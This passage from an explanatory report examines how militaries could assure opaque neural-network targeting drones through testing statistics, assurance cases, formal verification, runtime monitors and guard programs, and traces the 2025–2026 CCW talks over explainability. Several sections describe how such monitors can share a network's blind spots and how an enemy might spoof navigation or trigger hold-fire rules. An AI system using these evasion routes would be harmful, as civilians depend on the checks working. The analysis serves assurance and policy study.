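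A specific warning might also help. Instead of a heatmap, the screen could show "often wrong about lorries with cranes" whenever the operator is looking at one. The cadets' response to a single phrase about testing suggests that people can take in such information quickly, though none of these experiments tested such a warning. Warnings like this would work only for weaknesses that testers had already found, and only if the software could recognise the relevant feature, such as the crane.

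Improving the network's accuracy may make an operator more likely to miss its remaining mistakes, because someone who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to check the next one carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

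Testers can measure this by recording how often operators accept correct labels and how often they accept wrong ones, on footage where the truth is known. They can't fill the footage with mistakes, because operators would soon become more suspicious than they would be in the field. If the network is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an operator has to judge 5,000 vehicles to see 100 mistakes. At 20 seconds each, this takes about 28 hours. Ten operators could share the work in under three hours each, but the result would be an average for the group, and one of the ten might still be accepting almost everything.

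## Can an opaque weapon be assured without explaining it?

An army can test a drone's neural network, restrict where the drone flies and add programs that can stop it from firing, so it doesn't have to rely on operators alone to catch the drone's mistakes. In an assurance case, engineers set out how these measures together justify using the drone, and what could prove that argument wrong.

### An assurance case for the drone

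Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe how to build assurance cases for the US Department of Defense. They work for the department's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Every case starts from the same main claim, that the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" within its defined scope and throughout its life. Developers divide that claim into smaller ones, gather evidence for each, and keep improving the system until the people responsible accept the case.

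Suppose the vehicle-sorting drone attacks on its own, and its operating envelope is one road, by day, when there is no snow. A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it | What an explanation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network rarely labels civilian vehicles as military | Error rates for each kind of weather, angle and vehicle | A condition that nobody tested, such as lorries with cranes | Conditions that nobody had thought to test |
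| The drone attacks only inside its envelope | Checks of a simple program that can block an attack | A false position or an outdated map | Nothing |
| The drone holds fire when it sees something unfamiliar | Tests on vehicles left out of training | A civilian vehicle that the network treats as a familiar military one | Signs that the alarm shares the network's weakness |
| An enemy cannot easily make it attack civilians | Attempts by the army's own staff to fool it | A trick that they did not try | Features that an enemy could imitate |
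| The army notices mistakes and corrects them | Logs, checks after attacks, reports from units | Nobody checks, or nobody knows the cause | How wide a restriction has to be |

The army can get most of the benefits in the last column at least partly without explanations. For example, its staff can find ways to fool the network by trial and error. Explanations are hardest to replace when nobody suspects a weakness, or when the army wants to forbid only the attacks that a known fault makes dangerous.

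Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one way to control some risks, not as a condition of approval. They say users who understand an output may avoid a mishap, and they warn that engineers find it harder to diagnose failures without explainability. They also don't specify what level of error is acceptable, so two armies could apply the framework to the same drone with the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

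The framework is more useful for finding gaps between what different specialists check. In one of its examples, security testers look for ordinary software flaws and never try altered pictures, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts without considering that an altered picture could make it move dangerously. Each group approves its own part. If both have to support the same written claim, someone is more likely to notice that neither has tested the effect of altered pictures.

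### How aircraft makers get beyond testing

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in airliners at about one in a billion hours of flight. Nobody could establish such a rate by testing alone. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system beforehand and treat every failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is

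n / (n + m)

If a system has run for n hours without failing, and there is no other evidence of its reliability, the chance that it will run without failing for another n hours is 50 per cent, and for another 10n hours only about 9 per cent. To test for a billion hours, engineers would have to run one system for about 115,000 years, or a thousand copies for more than a century.

Aircraft engineers, however, know beforehand what each part of a conventional flight-control program is for, and they have checked that the code does it. If this gives them good reason to be 95 per cent sure that the program has no dangerous faults, they can be at least 95 per cent sure that it will run for any period without a dangerous failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, after n hours of testing without a failure, they can then expect about another 10n hours without one.

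Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning is available for neural networks, because nobody understands them well enough to have such confidence beforehand. A good enough explanation would therefore give a reason, which tests can't, to expect the network to get untested pictures right too. Researchers have begun to link groups of a network's units to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

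Delseny and colleagues had studied the same problem in 2021, in a group that included Airbus, Thales and the French defence procurement agency. They considered only networks that, like the drone's, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Even so, they identified seven main challenges for certification: estimating the probability of errors, coping with faults, specifying what the network should do, obtaining representative data, explaining the network, making it robust and verifying it. A perfect explanation method would still leave most of these challenges unsolved. They also left out cybersecurity, so their analysis doesn't cover an enemy who tries to deceive the network.

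An army might not need a failure rate nearly as low as an airliner's. Suppose it accepts one mislabelled civilian vehicle in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent trials without an error would support that rate, and a team with cameras could collect them in weeks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing may be enough where people need only modest confidence, though they mean systems that don't pose an immediate danger to life. Whether testing can be enough for an opaque weapon therefore depends heavily on the error rate an army will tolerate and the size of its fleet.

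### Testing each condition separately

The army also needs to know which conditions produce errors. Suppose testers distinguish five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four viewing angles and ten types of civilian vehicle. That makes 600 combinations. To show an error rate of at most about 1 per cent in each, they need 300 independent pictures per combination, or 180,000 in all, with no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent everywhere, about 30 of the 600 combinations would still pass by luck.

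A narrow operating envelope makes testing more manageable. If the drone flies only in full daylight and two kinds of weather, 80 combinations remain and the testers need 24,000 pictures.

The scheme has no category for cranes or roof racks unless somebody thinks of them. An explanation might suggest these categories, but so might an ordinary sample of traffic. If one lorry in 50 has a crane, a random sample of 3,000 lorries will include about 60 with cranes, and testers who sort the errors by hand will probably notice the pattern. The same sample would contain only about three examples of a feature found on one lorry in 1,000. Explanations could help testers more with such rare features, provided the feature appears in a picture they examine.

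### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. Engineers want to prove that changing either pixel by up to 0.1 can't alter its label. The network has two units:

A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

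It labels the picture "civilian" if A is greater than B. For the original picture, A is 0.8 and B is 0.4. A quick way to attempt the proof is to work out each unit's range separately. A lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and B lies between 0.2 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, so the quick method can't rule out a change of label.

A more careful calculation can. Both units stay above zero for all the permitted changes, so

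A − B = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6

which is never less than 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.1. The label is safe.

This was easy because neither unit could drop to zero. If a unit might be either zero or positive, the proof has to cover both cases, and each additional such unit can double the number of cases. Good verification programs can rule out many cases at once. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that, as of 2024, such guarantees worked only for relatively simple systems, not for systems such as a self-driving car's object detector.

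The proof also does not show whether the label is right. If engineers proved that small changes could not alter the bread van's wrong label, they would have proved that the drone repeats its mistake under all those changes. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that people want accurate perception, which is different from robustness to small changes. To prove accuracy, engineers would need a mathematical definition of a picture of a civilian lorry, and nobody has one.

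Verification is more promising when the inputs are quantities that people understand. For example, engineers could try to prove that an air-defence program never labels anything below a certain speed as a ballistic missile, even if they cannot explain the network in any other way.

### Alarms for unfamiliar pictures

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another program while it runs. One common type compares the numbers from a late layer of a neural network with those the training images produced, and raises an alarm if they are too far apart.

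Engineers have to set the limit beyond which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose 5 per cent of familiar vehicles exceed it, along with 80 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 20 vehicles in every 1,000 are unfamiliar, the monitor flags 16 of them and raises 49 false alarms. A drone that holds fire at every alarm would lose a few targets, but an operator who had to check all 65 alarms might soon start to dismiss them, since three-quarters are false.

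In 2025, Ngu and colleagues tested rules that did a related job by rejecting suspicious detections. Their figures for one set of simulated mixed-weather pictures imply that the rules removed roughly 70 per cent of the false detections and about 7 per cent of the correct ones.

A monitor might not protect the driver of the flour lorry. If the network responds to his crane as it does to part of a missile launcher, the numbers in its late layers will resemble those for launchers, and the monitor will classify the lorry as familiar. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in systems that predict what their sensors will detect and raise an alarm when the prediction fails. If such a system can't detect white trucks against clouds, it predicts no white trucks and detects none, so it raises no alarm until it hits one. They suggest using different kinds of sensor to make this less likely.

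An explanation could reveal that the network and the monitor both depend on the crane. Testers could also find this by showing the monitor a hundred lorries with cranes and counting the alarms, but they would first have to suspect that the crane mattered.

### A simple program that can overrule the network

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible. They propose a "guard", a conventional program that engineers can check thoroughly and that can overrule the AI. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems detect when the aircraft is about to leave and turn it back, whatever the AI has decided. They note that an industry guideline for uncrewed aircraft, F3269-17, endorses the general approach.

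The drone's guard might permit an attack only on the approved stretch of road, between certain hours, at least 500 metres from any school or hospital on its map, and no more than twice a day. Engineers can check each of these rules without knowing anything about the network. The daily limit also reduces the damage if everything else fails, because a drone that mislabels every vehicle can attack only two a day. The map is a weaker point, since a guard with an outdated map would not have protected the school at Minab.

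The guard can't distinguish a civilian lorry on the approved road from a military one. It would need to interpret images to do that, most likely with its own neural network, and engineers could vouch for that network no better than for the first. Bloomfield and Rushby regard perception as the hardest part of the problem for this reason. A second network still helps if it makes different mistakes, but they point out that nobody has a feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently.

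One proposal is to combine layers of control, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the other two reduce the chance of needing it.

Some weapons have a safer fallback than a self-driving car does. A car that brakes hard at every false alarm endangers the traffic behind it, whereas a drone that holds fire usually just misses a target. An air-defence battery doesn't have this advantage, because holding fire may let a missile through.

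An army can also change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated shuttle bus that runs on its own track and so doesn't need sophisticated perception. For the drone, the equivalent might be a stretch of road that civilians can't reach. The army would then rely on the boundary rather than the network to protect civilians, and would have to be sure that none were on the road.

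A drone needs only a clock and its position to enforce a limit such as "by day, on this road", but to enforce "not in smoke" it must recognise smoke. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a separate, carefully checked detector that identifies the current conditions and selects a guard designed for them. They think its task may be simple enough to do without AI, though they present this as an idea for research.

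### Building up a record in use

An army can start with a few drones in a small role, then expand their number and role if they perform well. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, proposes this for the Royal Navy, where Spayne is a weapon engineer. An autonomous system would at first receive only interim accreditation. It would earn full status through extensive use with consistently safe results, and the navy could withdraw the accreditation at any time. When they wrote the paper, they were still testing this accreditation model through interviews with specialists.

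For its first month, the drone might only label vehicles while people did the targeting. Ten drones that each label 500 vehicles a day would produce 150,000 labels in a month, nearly as many as the full set of 600 tests required. But the army can learn only from the labels that somebody checks against the real vehicle, and it would learn mostly how the drones perform in that month's weather and traffic.

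Once the drone starts attacking, its mistakes may be harder to find. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) cites research on American checks after attacks, which found that the data were often incomplete and that most checks assessed whether the attack had achieved its military purpose, rather than whether it had harmed civilians. Under these conditions, a drone could acquire an excellent safety record because nobody had checked for civilian harm.

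### When a hidden fault comes to light

Kwik mainly proposes that armies keep reviewing an AI system after they adopt it. He imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians over a month because a pattern on the region's traditional clothing, viewed from a certain angle, triggers a false identification. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents, and each commander may think his own was an isolated accident.

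Many rules require a new review when a weapon changes. In Kwik's example, the drones and their surroundings are the same as before, but the army has learned of a fault that was there from the start. He therefore wants reviewers to treat every approval as provisional, collect data from use without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as soon as they learn something important.

Pooling reports can reveal a problem that one platoon's reports would not. Suppose tests implied that a platoon's drones would misidentify a civilian about once every two months. Two or more cases in one month would then occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so a commander who recorded two might reasonably see no sign of a problem. If ten platoons each recorded two cases that month, the total would be 20 instead of the expected five. The probability of at least 20 by chance is less than one in a million.

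Kwik considers what a platoon commander should do before anyone knows the cause. In Kwik's view, the commander could reasonably stop using the drones, use them only where surveillance finds no local civilians, or use them only for defence in places without civilians. Another commander keeps using them as long as nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing. This commander has guessed the cause correctly, but Kwik calls the decision unreasonable because there is no evidence for the guess, only reports that the victims were local civilians.

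An explanation would be useful here. If engineers edited the pictures and confirmed that the clothing pattern triggered the error from one angle, the army could replace a broad restriction with a narrower one, though it would still have to consider whether related patterns had the same effect. Without a confirmed cause, the army can protect civilians equally well by restricting the drones more than necessary, but it loses some of their military use.

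Kwik acknowledges that repeated review doesn't prevent the first deaths. He also expects a formal review to take longer than the month in his example, so commanders have to act before it finishes. The monitoring takes staff and equipment from other work. He presents the scheme as good practice rather than an existing legal duty.

### Enemies and updates

Before the drone meets a real enemy, an army can have a red team play the enemy and try to fool the system. Kwik points out that an attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender can block only the weaknesses he knows about.

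The guard's rules are more reliable against an enemy than the network's test results, because painting a lorry doesn't change the drone's position or the time of day. An enemy could still transmit false satellite-navigation signals, so the guard should check the drone's position against another source, such as its motion sensors, and block attacks if the two disagree. An enemy who learns the envelope can also move his launchers at night, which leaves the civilians on the road no worse off but makes the drone less useful. He might also cover his vehicles with strange patterns to set off the monitor, because any rule that makes a drone hold fire in doubtful cases gives the enemy a reason to create them.

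Updates are a problem even without an enemy. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) observes that testing and evaluating a model can take longer than building the next one. If a supplier finishes a new version every two weeks and a review takes six, the supplier will have finished three newer versions by the time the army approves one. Cutting review steps to save time would be risky, because small changes to the training data can alter a network's behaviour in ways that are hard to identify.

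Wood, the philosopher quoted earlier, favours well-trained teams of people and machines over an explainability requirement. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The companies would decide how far to use them. This might catch problems early, but advisers who depend on a company's goodwill are a poor substitute for independent testers. Each new version would also still need testing.

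A written assurance case can reduce the need to repeat tests. If the engineers retrain the drone's network, its error rates are out of date, but the checks on the guard still count if the guard is unchanged. If another organisation replaces the program that ranks targets, the network's error rates still hold, but any claim about which vehicles the army will attack needs new tests because approval of the parts doesn't cover the whole system. Kapusta and colleagues require developers to track which versions are in use and to reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. The record helps only if the owners of the connected systems report their changes to each other.

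### Do test organisations have the staff?

The 24,000 pictures for the drone's narrow envelope need correct labels, which takes 200 hours at 30 seconds each. If the supplier delivers a new version every two weeks and the testers use new pictures each time, so that the engineers can't tune the network to the test, labelling alone would occupy two or three people full time. Somebody also has to take the pictures, check the guard, run the red team and follow up on attacks.

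Assurance also requires unusual skills. Spayne and colleagues found that the British system divides responsibility between authorities that certify equipment and those that train people. The usual methods for certifying software don't suit a learned model, and the training authorities aren't equipped to check training data. Spayne and colleagues propose specialist assurance to fill this gap. They also expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify, and advise buyers to ask first whether a task needs autonomy.

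The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees how the armed services test major weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that it had 94 staff at the time. Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

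Reports differ on the size of the cuts. A reduction from 94 people to 46 is about half, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports a staff cut of about 74 per cent and a budget cut of nearly 80 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 82 civilians who worked there, so the larger figures probably include vacant posts.

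A year later, the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the reorganised office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 active projects on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Frequently updated AI software may well be a natural candidate for that route.

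The auditors warned of a risk but did not find that a faulty AI weapon had reached American troops. The services also have their own test teams, which could do much of the work on a drone like this one. But those teams belong to the organisations that want the weapon, which is a good reason for an independent office to check their results. DOT&E has written that shortages of testing resources compromise the department's ability to test and field effective weapons. As of August, the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

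By then the office had also removed its reports from public view. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for material that had been public for years. According to Military Times, an official told Federal News Network that enemies could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some basis, since a list of the conditions in which the drone's network fails would help anyone trying to hide a launcher from it. But without the reports, outside researchers are much less likely to find out whether anyone has tested such a weapon on lorries with cranes.

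## What do military policy and international law require?

An army has to test its drone, write an assurance case and keep every picture only if a treaty, an order or a contract requires it. Treaties bind the states that join them, while a defence ministry's policy binds its own staff and the ministry can change it. Diplomats and humanitarian organisations have also drafted rules on autonomous weapons that are not yet binding.

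International humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to a war may fight, already applies to the drone. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons therefore do not operate "in a legal vacuum". None of these rules mentions explanation, and people disagree about whether they implicitly require it.

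### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The state must do this during the weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Reviewers might conclude that forces could lawfully use the drone on a desert road that only military vehicles can reach, but not in a town.

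The article does not mention explanation, testing or software. It leaves each state to decide who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether anyone outside the government sees the result. A reviewer who finds the test results insufficient to support a conclusion can refuse to approve the drone, but the article doesn't require an explanation of how the network assigns its labels.

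Some large military powers, including the United States, have not joined the protocol. Ukraine's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

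### American, NATO and British policy

Military policies deal with explanation more directly than Article 36 does. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires suitable technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

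The directive tells the department's own people how to design a weapon. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before forces receive them, so they could reject a system that is badly explained. But the same officials judge what is appropriate, and the directive sets no minimum for how closely an explanation must match what a network computed. An official who had never heard of testing heatmaps against a random network might accept one that would look the same on such a network.

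In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which is explainability and traceability. Under this principle, they commit to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO or national bodies check this. The commitment is political and does not specify who has to understand a system or how well.

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar principle in 2022, under which the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must plan for this from the start. This is more demanding than NATO's principle because it covers individual outputs as well as the system. But the ministry decides how much understanding is appropriate, including for an operator who has 20 seconds to look at a lorry. JSP 936, which the ministry published in 2024, turns its principles into instructions for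 staff who develop or use AI.

### The ban that the ICRC proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. Unlike the military policies, this rule would set a condition of use, and a treaty containing it would bind every state that joined.

The proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects rather than how it works. It could cover a munition that homes in on radars, even though the munition works simply, because its user may not know which radar it will hit. It might not cover the opaque drone on a road that civilians cannot reach, if the commander can say in advance what kinds of vehicle it could hit there. How much a weapon's workings matter would depend on the meaning of "sufficiently", which the proposal leaves open.

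The ICRC also wants two limits that would apply however well people understood a weapon. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, a change that an autonomous weapon could easily miss.

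Under the second limit, the drone's network would no longer have to determine what an ordinary lorry was being used for, which is among its hardest tasks. The limit would not have saved the driver of the flour lorry, because the network misidentified his crane as part of a missile launcher, which is military by nature.

### The draft of December 2025

States have discussed rules for lethal autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to agree on "elements of an instrument" for these weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft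 as the talks went on.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, contains a prohibition close to the ICRC's, but without the word "explained". States may not use weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under a milder provision, states "should" ensure, before deployment and throughout a weapon's life, that its capabilities, limitations and "anticipated effects in different circumstances, are understood".

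The draft does not specify who must understand these things. It lists testing (including realistic simulations) and training for commanders and operators as the two means of achieving that understanding. An army could therefore meet this provision by finding out how the drone behaves and teaching its soldiers the results, even if nobody knew why the network mislabelled lorries with cranes. A separate provision calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces", but the word "explainability" does not appear in the draft.

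The draft doesn't require traceability either. States must have effective ways of investigating possible violations, but an army could still use a drone that records nothing, because the draft doesn't require states to keep the pictures, software versions and logs that investigators would need.

Earlier versions included some of this language. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants at an online consultation in January noticed that the wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was gone. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to restore that wording along with explainability, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without all four.

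Two other provisions matter for systems that learn. Under the first, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters by itself, including through real-time machine learning. Under the second, they should review changes to an existing weapon that have a "significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. Delegations later argued over whether to use "significant", "substantial" or "material". The choice may matter less for neural networks than they supposed, because engineers who retrain one on 200 extra pictures of bread vans cannot tell how much its behaviour has changed until they test it again.

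The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. It does not cover software that recommends targets to people, such as Maven, so it would not have applied to the recommendation that put the school at Minab on a target list.

### The dispute over four words

The draft report that in den Bosch circulated in July restored the missing terms. According to the ICRC, it required the weapons' "operation and functioning" to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegations took up the paragraph containing these requirements on 2 September, two days before the group's final session ended.

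In the transcript of a morning session at the United Nations, Pakistan's delegate made the fullest case for requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The delegate argued that commanders have to judge in advance whether an attack will comply with the law. They can do this only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability) and it keeps behaving that way (reliability). Afterwards, the state has to investigate and hold individuals to account, which Pakistan considered impossible without traceability and explainability.

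This argument's point about accountability supports traceability more convincingly than explainability. The investigators of the Uber crash needed the car's records to assign responsibility, but they didn't need an explanation of the software's labels. That explanation might still have mattered if someone had blamed the engineers who trained the classifier.

The United States rejected any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", arguing that humanitarian law contains no such rule. It proposed a text that tied understanding to the existing rules on attack. Under that text, states should, as appropriate, test a weapon's reliability to ensure that people can understand its capabilities, limitations and effects and can use it lawfully. The text left out predictability, traceability and explainability. An army could satisfy it with good test results for the drone, even if no one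 could later reconstruct the attack on the bread van.

Russia's delegate objected that the terms were undefined and said Moscow did not understand exactly what they meant or how states would apply them, though he offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also said that no agreed technical or legal definition existed, but accepted that the people in charge need a weapon that works in a well-understood and predictable way. The objection has some force, since specialists also use these words in different senses. But states already use terms such as "feasible" precautions and "disproportionate" harm, which are hardly more precise.

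Several governments wanted to keep the terms but soften them. The chair had removed "adequate" in August because some delegations found it ambiguous, and Türkiye objected that the paragraph now seemed to demand a guarantee. "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems," its delegate said. Singapore agreed that a qualifier should return. Australia suggested that the qualifier should measure whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law. By that standard, a short list of known weaknesses that included the cranes might be enough for the drone's commander.

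Britain would have kept explainability and dropped traceability. Its delegate argued that traceability, as engineers use the word, means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and is therefore closely related to explainability. The two are related, but an army could produce a heatmap for every label and still have no record of which pictures trained the network. Britain also wanted outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using the system, which would include engineers and commanders but not necessarily a court or a victim's family.

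Mexico, Peru and Ukraine supported the paragraph. Ukraine called it "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a reliable and predictable weapon, but gave no separate reason for traceability or explainability. That is understandable from a country at war, since soldiers benefit from reliability immediately, months before traceability helps investigators.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

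In den Bosch circulated a new draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that an understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood", a phrase the American proposal had used the day before. He kept the disputed terms but added an explanation of what they meant in this context.

Suppose the drone's manual warns that the network often mislabels lorries fitted with cranes, and the operator has never read it. Her army has failed to ensure that she understands the drone's limitations, but it can argue that those limitations can be understood. Under the new wording, armies therefore have to do less to train their people. Designers may have to do more, because training cannot make up for limitations that nobody can work out. If people need only be able to understand the drone's capabilities, limitations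 and effects, good testing may be enough, and the network can stay opaque.

| Version | Understanding | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | States should ensure that capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Not mentioned |
| 7 July 2026 | States should still ensure understanding | Required, along with predictability, reliability and traceability |
| 3 September 2026 | States should ensure that the weapon "can be understood" | Present, but weaker than the other three, in Chile's reading |
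| Final report, September 2026 | People can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, in the chair's summary | Not mentioned in the chair's summary |

That afternoon, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three terms, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru, which had asked for explainability a day earlier, now praised the draft for its provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability. Most delegations accepted the draft as a compromise, and several warned that any further change could cause it to fail.

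The new draft also omits a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. The paragraph would have applied when an army bought a weapon, well before anyone used it. Türkiye had objected that it would create a new obligation extending into procurement and industrial policy. In den Bosch said that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and others regretted its removal.

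The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of that week. In den Bosch later presented it to the member states, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. Austria welcomed the agreement but said that it fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

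Even this text is not binding. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated shortly before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text referred only to duties each state already had. It added that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. If other governments take the same view, an ally whose soldiers die in a mistaken attack could not rely on the text to obtain the images used to train the network.

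### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states then had to decide what to do with the report. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, needed consensus.

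Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Russia had said in September that existing law fully applied, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

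China's position was less clear. It had told the experts that some of its concerns about the draft remained unanswered, but did not name those concerns in that statement. After the experts adopted the report, China welcomed the result, supported further rules within the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. None of this committed China to explainability or to a binding treaty. Britain also wanted a new mandate with broad support, and stressed that the talks should stay within the convention.

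The conference ended with states agreeing to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. A group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

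According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. The new mandate is for the experts to produce an instrument, which is more than a list of elements. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028, and the dispute over explainability remains unresolved until then.

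### Anthropic's terms of use

Suppliers can also set conditions through their contracts. Varella (2026), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for a campaign group that favours a treaty, describes a dispute over such conditions a few weeks before the experts' March session. Anthropic's terms for its language model Claude prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms, and when Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

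Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for the restriction on weapons. He called the most advanced models "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and said that nobody had yet built the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers. Neither reason concerns explainability. Even if engineers could explain every answer Claude gave, Amodei could still object that too many of the answers were wrong.

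The restriction was also narrow. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where it helped rank targets in Maven. Because people approved those targets, this was decision support, which a ban on weapons without human oversight did not obviously cover.

Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Varella reports that the agreement bars the department from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore adds little to existing rules. Directive 3000.09 refers to appropriate levels of human judgement, and at the March session the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control", proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that the clause does not restrict a particular weapon because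 no policy requires human control of it. The department could also loosen the restriction by rewriting its directive, unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing.

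## Should explainability be a condition of deployment?

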